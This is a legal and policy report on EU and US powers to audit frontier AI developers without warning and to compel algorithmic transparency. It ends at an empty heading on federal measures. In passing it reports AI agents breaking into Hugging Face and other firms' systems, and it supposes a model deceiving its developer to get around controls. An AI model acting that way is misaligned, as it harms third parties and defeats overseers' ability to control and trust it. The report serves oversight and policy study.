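# Unannounced systemic-risk audits of AI developers and the legal power to compel algorithmic transparency

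## What an unannounced audit of an AI developer is

An unannounced audit of an AI developer is an examination of the company, its records or its models that begins without warning. It checks whether the company controls risks large enough to affect a whole society or market. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, although AI systems now inform decisions that affect billions of people.

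As of early December 2026, there is no public report of any regulator carrying out an unannounced audit of a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models). Regulators have had reason to consider one since the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and three other firms. So far, regulators have responded by requesting information in writing. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent developers questions in August. In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer protection and competition, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent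 safety incidents*. On 6 December the EU was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, and formal probes could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A regulator could have carried out an audit that went unreported, but that seems unlikely for companies under this much press attention.

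### What, who and how much warning

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic review of an organisation's conduct, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the claims are accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more loosely, to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. None of these definitions depends on whether the developer is told in advance. An unannounced audit starts without warning but may examine anything that an announced one would.

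An audit could examine the company's safety practices, its records or the model itself. Practices include who can stop a launch and what staff do when a test goes wrong. Records include test results, system logs and internal messages. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model that never reaches customers can still do harm. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), relays a finding by safety experts that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training run continue. If that is right, testing the finished model would not have revealed it, and an auditor would have needed the logs and access to staff.

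The examiner may be a regulator, an expert whom the regulator appoints, or a firm that the developer hires. Companies also audit themselves, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. In the EU, market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while independent "notified bodies" assess some high-risk systems.

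Stein and colleagues looked at nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to see when governments do the work themselves. Public bodies took a larger part where possible harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, officials help to design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the security evidence, and officials only check the auditors. The study concludes that governments should take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and could leave much of the governance and security work to private auditors under public oversight. It describes who audits but does not measure whether the audits work. The need for surprise also limits who can do the audit, because a hired auditor works under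 a contract with the company and can turn up unannounced only if the company has agreed to that in advance, while a regulator can rely on the law.

The warning a company gets before an audit ranges from none to several weeks. The purest form of unannounced audit, with no warning at all, appears in EU product-safety law. Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities the power to make unannounced on-site inspections and to acquire samples under a cover identity, which for a chatbot might only mean opening an ordinary account. A few hours' notice gives a company time to call its lawyers and perhaps brief its staff. A few weeks might be enough to rewrite a safety policy or run the tests it had skipped. A company may also know that an investigation is open without knowing the day of the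 visit.

Some arrangements would make advance notice partly irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly, such as how a model responds through its programming interface. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. These teams would already be on site, so they would have no visits to announce.

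### Requests, evaluations, inspections and periodic audits

People often run these four tools together, though the amount of warning differs sharply between them.

A request for information is a formal written demand for documents or answers within a set time. *Article 91* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires the European Commission to give the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for a false or incomplete answer (European Commission, online edition). The FTC's subpoenas are the American example. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The weakness of a request is that the company knows the question, has time to prepare, and finds and assembles the answer itself.

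Model evaluation is technical testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Developers typically give outsiders access for such testing through individually negotiated contracts. In the EU, access can be compulsory. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request access through a programming interface or to the source code, and this request must also state a period for compliance.

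An inspection is a visit to premises, or a remote equivalent, under a legal power. For example, AI Office officials could arrive at the European office of a company that runs a chatbot on its own model. Under *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu), they could enter, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, these powers began on 2 August 2026, six days after the amending law entered into force. The powers cover AI systems but not the models underneath.

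In a periodic third-party audit, an outside auditor returns at regular intervals, so the company knows roughly when to expect it. American state laws on frontier AI rely partly on yearly audits of this kind, according to Huxiu. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the peak of current practice and think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A level 4 periodic audit would come closest to an unannounced one, since both allow for the possibility that the company is hiding something.

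### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

An audit for systemic risk covers less than AI safety in general. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model into the many products that rely on it.

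An AI agent that can break into well-defended networks is a plausible example of a systemic risk. Only very capable models can do it, the damage affects public security, and every product built on the model may inherit the ability. A chatbot that gets bus timetables wrong is not a systemic risk, even if it inconveniences many people.

Brundage and colleagues give auditors a more concrete list: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal; failures of information security, such as theft of a model; and social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Their list is wider than the EU definition. For instance, it includes the theft of one company's user data, which would not by itself be a systemic risk under the Act.

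Regulators also need a quick way to tell which models to look at. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, they reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days.

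The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can change the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a first attempt to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. Recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for benchmarks to supplement the threshold and for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude proxy for danger because a more efficient training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

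### The model and the system

ChatGPT is an AI system that combines a model with a chat window, stored conversations, search tools and filters. The model is the trained network, one of OpenAI's GPT series, that turns an input into an output. Other companies can build their own systems on the same model. According to European Commission guidance, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it also counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

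The AI Office has different legal powers over AI systems and the models underneath them. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, it supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model, with some exceptions. It also supervises systems within very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT appears to fit the first description, so the AI Office could visit OpenAI's European premises without warning to check ChatGPT, but to check the underlying GPT model it would have to send a request with a deadline.

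Unreleased models may also fall outside the Act, because the definition in Article 3 excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's commentary considers this a serious gap, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was in internal testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A recital available at artificialintelligenceact.eu supports broader coverage. It exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models, but adds that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to their obligations. The question remains open because a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it.

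### Transparency to whom

Algorithmic transparency is disclosure of how a model or system was built and works. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from explainability, which is whether humans can understand a system's decisions, and from auditability, which is whether the system can be independently checked. Auditors can check a system whose individual outputs nobody can explain, provided that logs and documentation exist. These records are often missing, and an unannounced audit cannot recover information that nobody recorded. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers treat documentation as optional and too slow for the pace of their work.

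The legal basis for disclosure depends on who receives it. A regulator needs an investigative power, such as the one in Article 91, and usually owes the company confidentiality in return. Disclosure to the public requires a general legal duty that applies without a request. For example, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 EU rules have required chatbots to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes to carry a label, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected job applicant needs an individual right to an explanation of the decision, and the employer rather than the developer may be the one who owes it. Verma and colleagues cite European ethics guidelines from 2019 that call for explanations suited to the person concerned, but guidelines alone do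 not give that person an enforceable right.

Distinguishing the public from regulators prevents some bad arguments, because a company can have a good reason to keep the details of a security test from the public but not from a regulator. Martino Lena points out that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that no one compels them to disclose these as decisions to either audience. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. It would inform the public first, but an inspector could also use it as a list of decisions to ask about.

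### The order of the work

A regulator planning an unannounced audit would go through these steps:

1. Find a legal power that reaches the company and whatever the regulator wants to examine, and check its limits.
2. Ask for information, through voluntary dialogue or a formal request.
3. Decide whether to give notice of a visit.
4. Enter the premises, copy records, question staff and deal with any refusal.
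5. Test the model.
6. Respect the rights of the company and of third parties, from the first demand to the last use of the evidence.

The AI Office prefers to start by asking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Asking is cheaper and less hostile than a visit, but the company also learns from every question what interests the regulator. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the August requests included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that received these questions can make a fair guess at which files an inspector would open first. A regulator that wants its audit to be a surprise may therefore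 have to ask only routine questions beforehand, or none.

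## Legal powers in the European Union

The AI Act has two sets of enforcement powers, one for general-purpose models (Articles 88 to 94) and one for AI systems (Articles 74 to 76). Only one set includes unannounced visits. The AI Office uses both, often against the same company, so what it can find out may depend on which set it relies on.

National regulators have almost no role in supervising general-purpose AI models. According to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on these models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority has to ask the AI Office for help if it is investigating a high-risk system (one with a sensitive use, such as hiring) and cannot get information about the underlying model. Under the European Commission's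 text of Article 75, the AI Office can enforce access to that information and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

### Powers over models

Article 91 lets the European Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 53 covers matters such as technical documentation and copyright policy. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. Article 91 does not let officials question engineers directly or search servers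 for information the provider left out.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, either to assess compliance when the replies under Article 91 were insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a "qualified alert" (a formal warning) from the scientific panel. The office does not have to ask for documents before a systemic-risk evaluation, so it could go straight to testing after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in if the Act covers the model.

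The company would know in advance that the AI Office planned to test its model. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board. This does not itself alert the company, but it takes time and reveals the plan to representatives of all 27 member states. Article 92 of the AI Act then requires the Commission to send the company a request for access to the model, stating the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing. Before sending the request, the Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards, which would give it even more warning.

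The deadline could be short, because the Act sets no minimum. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, time periods start on the working day after the event that triggers them. If the Commission sent a request on a Friday, the period would start on Monday, which seems to be the least warning the law allows. The AI Office would probably give much more in practice, because the company would need time to set up access. The Office's decision must specify the technical means and conditions of that access, which can extend to the model's weights. The company can also ask for an extension.

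The deadline applies to the request for access, not to the evaluation, and a tester with an ordinary paid account does not need to request access. The AI Office could therefore arguably consult the Board and then evaluate a released model as any customer sees it, without telling the company. It would still need to request access to examine the weights or test a version without the usual filters, which an auditor worried about hidden capabilities would most want to do.

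If the Commission finds a problem, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request three kinds of action:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 is about companies outside the EU appointing a representative inside it)
- measures to reduce a risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

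The Commission can demand specific measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation, so the company will have had warning. It can request withdrawal or recall without an evaluation, but only where "necessary and appropriate". If a company with a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

Under its implementing rules, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission may therefore be able to block a model at very short notice, even though it cannot carry out an unannounced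 inspection of the company that made it. A company would probably challenge the power to order these measures, arguing that an implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but cannot add new powers to it.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Under the text of Article 18 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order, communicate it without delay and explain how to challenge it. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent.

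That last right could delay the Commission's use of Article 92. The implementing rules describe a demand for access to a model as a "decision", so a company could argue that it is entitled to ten working days to comment before the Commission adopts one. This would give the company two weeks' warning on top of whatever deadline followed. The Commission could reply that Article 18 is meant for measures such as recalls, and that a hearing before every step of fact-finding would make investigations unworkable. The Commission's argument seems stronger, but the wording of Article 18 ("any measure, decision or order") gives the company's argument some support.

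The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model, breaking the Act's substantive rules, giving misleading information and ignoring a measure under Article 93. Some commentary describes a lower ceiling for refusing access, but the text does not contain one.

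The single ceiling on fines matters because some companies that expect an evaluation to go badly would presumably refuse it if the fine for refusing were much lower than the fine for being caught. The equal ceiling weakens that incentive but does not remove it, since a company that refuses might still avoid a recall. Daily penalties would help, but Article 101 expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. It mentions "periodic penalty payments" in passing, in a sentence on how to set the amount.

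Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years to impose the fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it stops. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period pauses while a case is before the EU's Court of Justice. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce the fine. These periods are long compared with the life of a model, so the Commission could fine a company for a model the company retired years earlier.

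### Surprise visits to check AI systems

The AI Office can make surprise visits only to check the AI systems it supervises, which are mainly those from the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. The European Commission's edition of Article 75 lists four exceptions to that main group:

- systems related to products such as medical devices and toys, which have their own safety laws
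- systems used in critical infrastructure
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, where another regulator already supervises them
- systems used in the administration of justice

National authorities supervise these, unless they are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The idea of unannounced inspections by the AI Office predates the 2026 amendment. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) reproduces the original wording, which gave the AI Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" where the same provider had developed the model and the system. Those powers include unannounced inspections, but legislators had written them for national authorities, and the original article did not explain how an EU body would use them. A company could also avoid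 the provision by putting its model and its chatbot into separate subsidiaries.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) closed the loophole and added the detail. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have left much of that detail to a later implementing act adopted by the Commission itself. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, instead wrote the powers and their limits into the law. National governments seem to have wanted to protect their own regulators' jurisdiction. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from February, one recital is about keeping an AI Office scheme for supervised testing from overlapping with national schemes. The final law includes the exceptions listed above and requires the AI Office to tell the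 national authority before it inspects. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council agreed on 29 June.

*Article 75a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the AI Office the powers in Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020 and allows it to conduct "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" under points (d) and (e) of that list. Point (d) is the power to make unannounced inspections, though the new article does not use the word "unannounced". Point (e), in the EUR-Lex text, is the power to enter premises to find non-compliance and obtain evidence. Regulation 2019/1020 covers products, and the authorities that use it mostly deal with goods such as toasters and power tools. The European Commission's *Article 74* extends it to AI by treating every AI system under the Act as a "product" for this purpose.

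A company could argue that it is entitled to a hearing before an inspection too, because the amendment extends the Article 18 rights to companies that run AI systems. This argument is much weaker than the one about model access, since an inspection with ten working days' notice would not be unannounced.

The AI Office must notify a company when it formally opens an investigation. But Article 75a also allows it to use its powers before then, so officials can preserve surprise by inspecting first. They must inform the national market surveillance authority before the inspection. They must also explain to the company the inspection's subject and purpose, the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice, but only when they conduct the inspection.

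Once inside, officials can copy records on any medium and record what staff tell them. They can also seal rooms, but only for as long as the inspection requires. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, and would probably need them for anything technical. It can also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf under national law.

Before or after a visit, the AI Office can also order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them, and to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. A retention order sent before the visit would warn the company, so it makes more sense to deliver it when inspectors arrive. The order would also cover records kept outside the building.

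If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office and can call the police. Some member states require a judge's permission to enter business premises, and the AI Office may also apply for permission as a precaution. The judge checks that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

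Refusing an inspection also costs a company more than refusing access to a model. The AI Office can fine the company and add periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the refusal lasts. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day.

### Samples under a cover identity, and source code

Article 14(4)(j) may prove more useful than the right to enter a building. It allows authorities to acquire samples under a cover identity, then inspect and reverse-engineer them. Under Article 74, they may do this remotely. An official could open an account under an invented name and put thousands of questions to a chatbot over several weeks. The company would take the official for an ordinary customer and would have no chance to adjust the chatbot's behaviour for the regulator.

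The AI Office appears to have this power without extra conditions. Article 75a sets conditions for information requests and on-site inspections, but none for samples. In a recital to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council explain that the AI Office may rely on the general powers wherever the new articles have not specified them. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering and false names, but they would presumably not bind an authority using a statutory power. A company could still close an account that it found suspicious for other reasons.

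An official who samples a chatbot also learns about the model, because the model produces the answers. If the official can get the chatbot to give detailed help with a cyberattack, the model has that ability. A refusal does not show that the model lacks it, because the refusal could come from the model's training or from a separate filter in the chatbot, and an outside tester often cannot tell which.

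Source code has more protection. Under the European Commission's text of Article 74(13), an authority gets access to it only for a high-risk system and only after a reasoned request. The code must also be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and testing based on the company's own data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

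An inspector who copied source code during a surprise visit, treating it as one of the "books, data and other material", would take a legal risk. The same recital bars the AI Office from using a related general power to get around the limits on a specific one, and Article 75a requires the AI Office to set a deadline when it asks for source code or training data. For a high-risk system, a court could well decide that the copying circumvented these rules. The position is less clear for an ordinary chatbot, because Article 74(13) applies only to high-risk systems. An order to provide access to the system might cover some of its code.

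### How far a surprise visit reaches

Officials may enter only premises "located in the Union". For most frontier developers, this excludes the laboratories where they train and test their models. A European office may contain mainly lawyers, salespeople and policy staff, with some engineers. Records are easier to reach, because staff in Dublin can often open files on a server in California. Article 75a lets officials examine data "irrespective of the medium" of storage but does not specify where the data must be, whereas the general power to demand documents, in Article 14(4)(a), explicitly applies wherever the company stores them. A company could argue from this difference that an inspector may not pull files from an American server. The AI Office would reply that the inspector is looking at a screen in Dublin. Even if the AI Office lost, it could demand the same files in writing, but the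 company would then have advance notice.

The AI Office can also check only duties that already apply. The inspection powers began on 2 August 2026, the general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, but most of the substantial duties that inspectors could check start later. The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The source-code power therefore has almost no use for now, because an authority cannot need the code to assess requirements that do not yet apply.

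As of December 2026, an inspector could check compliance with three main sets of rules. The first bans certain practices, and since 2 December it has covered certain systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The second requires transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. It also requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text, and those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. The third requires companies to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though this duty alone would hardly justify an unannounced inspection.

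None of these is a duty to control systemic risk. Article 55 places the systemic-risk duties on the provider of the model, while Article 75a allows inspections only for the tasks in its own section of the Act, which covers AI systems. This is a bigger limit than the one on premises, because even a frontier laboratory in Paris could not be inspected without notice over systemic risk.

The high-risk requirements will narrow the gap somewhat when they take effect, because they cover risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. But they will apply only to systems with particular uses, and a general chatbot may not count as high-risk.

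### Using what inspectors find

Inspectors checking the chatbot might find an email about a failed safety test on the model. The last paragraph of Article 75a limits the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including the chapter on models. Read literally, this lets the AI Office use the email in a case about the model. Since one company or group makes both products, the evidence concerns a company the Office already supervises. The EUR-Lex text of Regulation 2019/1020 also allows market surveillance authorities to use any document or finding as evidence for their investigations, whatever its format.

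The company's best answer would be that the AI Office has to state the subject and purpose of an inspection and cannot search beyond them. Courts have dealt with similar disputes in competition cases. Coming across the email while reading the chatbot's records seems defensible under the text, but going through the model team's files in the hope of finding it would look like an attempt to gain a power to inspect models, which the legislators did not grant.

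Even if the AI Office could not use the email directly, having seen it would make a request under Article 91 much easier to write, because the article requires the Commission to specify what it wants. The company could no longer expect a vague answer to go unnoticed, and it faces a fine for an incomplete one.

### Unannounced checks on real-world tests

The AI Act also provides for surprise inspections of systems that are not yet on the market. Companies may test high-risk systems on real people before launch, for example by running a hiring tool on actual applications. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, member states must give their market surveillance authorities the power to carry out "unannounced remote or on-site inspections" of these tests. For these inspections, the word "unannounced" appears in the Act itself.

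artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76* allows an authority to suspend or end a test on its territory, or require changes, if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think that a company is breaking the testing conditions. The authority must give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The 2026 amendment also allows member states to permit real-world tests of AI in products such as machinery and aircraft. Member states that do so must apply the same rules on inspections.

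This is the closest EU law comes to a surprise check on AI before its release, but it would not have helped with last summer's incidents because it covers only trials of high-risk systems. A laboratory's internal test of a new model does not count as one unless the company is trying out a high-risk use. The rules that define which systems are high-risk also do not apply until December 2027, when the other high-risk provisions start, so a company could argue that it has no "high-risk" test to inspect before then.

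### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also gives the Commission powers over some of the same companies. It applies to platforms and search engines generally, but the strongest powers apply to "very large" ones, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess their own systemic risks, such as effects on elections and public health, and pay for an independent audit every year. "Systemic risk" here means harm from a platform's service, which differs from its meaning in the AI Act.

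Article 69 of the Digital Services Act contains an inspection power much like the one in Article 75a. Officials can enter premises, copy records, seal rooms, question staff and require on-site explanations of the company's algorithms, IT systems and data handling. The Commission must state the inspection's subject, purpose and starting date in its decision, but it does not have to send the decision in advance, so officials could hand it over on arrival.

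Article 72 gives the Commission the power to compel algorithmic transparency. The Commission can order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep documents. The access and retention orders in Article 75a of the AI Act closely follow this model.

The best-known use of these investigative powers involves the social network X. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about the system that recommends posts, ordered it to preserve documents about future changes to that system, and requested access to some of its technical interfaces. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep documents about Grok, its built-in chatbot. The Commission made these demands in writing, giving up surprise to make sure that X kept the evidence.

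The Digital Services Act and the AI Act both apply to an AI system inside a very large platform. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the platform's own risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits under the Digital Services Act are the "first point of entry" for assessing the system, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The same recital allows officials to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which a company under investigation has little reason to do. An inspector who visits a platform under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act therefore cannot count on using the results in an AI Act case about the platform's model, even though the Commission enforces both laws.

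### One company, one chatbot and one model

The table shows what the AI Office could do if it heard a rumour that a company had ignored bad results in a cyberattack test. In this example, the company is American and sells a chatbot in Europe through an office in Dublin. The chatbot runs on the company's own model, which counts as a model with systemic risk.

| What the AI Office wants | Power | Warning to the company |
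|---|---|---|
| See how the chatbot answers ordinary users | Samples under a cover identity, Article 14(4)(j) of Regulation 2019/1020 | None |
| Look through the chatbot's records in Dublin and question staff there | Inspection, Article 75a | None |
| Stop the company from deleting the chatbot's records | Retention order, Article 75a | None before the order arrives |
| Read the chatbot's source code | Article 74(13), if the chatbot is high-risk | A reasoned request with a deadline |
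| Read the model's cyberattack test results | Article 91 | A request with a deadline |
| Test the model without the chatbot's filters | Article 92 | A request with reasons and a deadline, after the AI Office consults the Board |
| Take the model off the market | Article 93, or interim measures | Usually at least ten working days to respond, possibly none if urgent |

The rumour is about the model, so the AI Office would have to start with a written request for the test results. Meanwhile, the office could secretly sample the chatbot to see whether the chatbot helps with cyberattacks. It could visit Dublin only if it also had a reason to check the chatbot, such as a complaint about unlabelled synthetic images.

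If another company had built the chatbot on the same model, a national authority would supervise the chatbot, unless it was part of a very large platform, and could inspect that company without warning. The American developer would receive only requests about its model. The developer could therefore avoid most surprise inspections by selling only access to its model instead of its own chatbot.

Real files will not divide as neatly as the table suggests. A single safety report may cover both the model and the chatbot's filters, and the same engineers may work on both. Inspectors in Dublin could reasonably copy such a report if it bore on the complaint about the chatbot. If they found a memo purely about the model, it would be safer to leave it and have the Commission send an Article 91 request naming the memo that day. A retention order might stop the company from deleting the memo before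 the deadline, since these orders can cover documents needed to assess compliance with the whole AI Act. But the AI Office may issue them only as part of its work on systems, so the company could dispute the order too.

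## Legal powers to enter and inspect in the United States

No American law written for frontier AI gives an official the right to enter a developer's offices. The state laws require developers to publish and report information, and federal agencies test models before release only if developers agree. The rule that comes closest to allowing an unannounced audit is from California's privacy regulator and covers personal information. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits how any authority could use such a power, but it allows more scope for unannounced inspections than one might expect.

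### State laws on frontier AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property, for example through a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight.

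The quarterly reports cover unreleased models, which EU law may not cover. But developers write the reports themselves, and SB 53 contains no power to demand the underlying documents, test a model or enter premises. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law gives nobody an express right to see it. California's Attorney General would have to issue an investigative subpoena under the state's general Government Code powers, or sue and obtain the documents during the lawsuit. A developer that misleads the public about its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the Attorney General has no quick way to detect this.

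Employees may be the best source of that information. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Last summer's break-in at Hugging Face therefore might not have qualified unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls.

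SB 53 also bars cities from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot pass its own inspection ordinance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses California's thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also give the office their New York addresses and the names of anyone who owns 5% or more. Penalties rise to $3 million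 for repeat violations. Wiley lists no right to test a model or visit a developer's New York addresses.

The new office can also write regulations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its authority as broad. The office could probably demand more documents, because the Act mentions additional reporting and publication requirements. A regulation letting officials enter a laboratory would be much harder to defend, since entry is neither reporting nor publication. The department examines banks and insurers on site, but under separate statutes.

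Legislators in both states considered compulsory audits and dropped them. *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo, reports that a draft of SB 53 required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, that an amendment removed this requirement in September 2025, and that an early draft of the RAISE Act had a similar clause. The memo argues that both laws now depend on developers' own assurances. That seems right for routine cases, though even the deleted clauses would have required only scheduled audits by firms the developers had hired.

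### Federal measures

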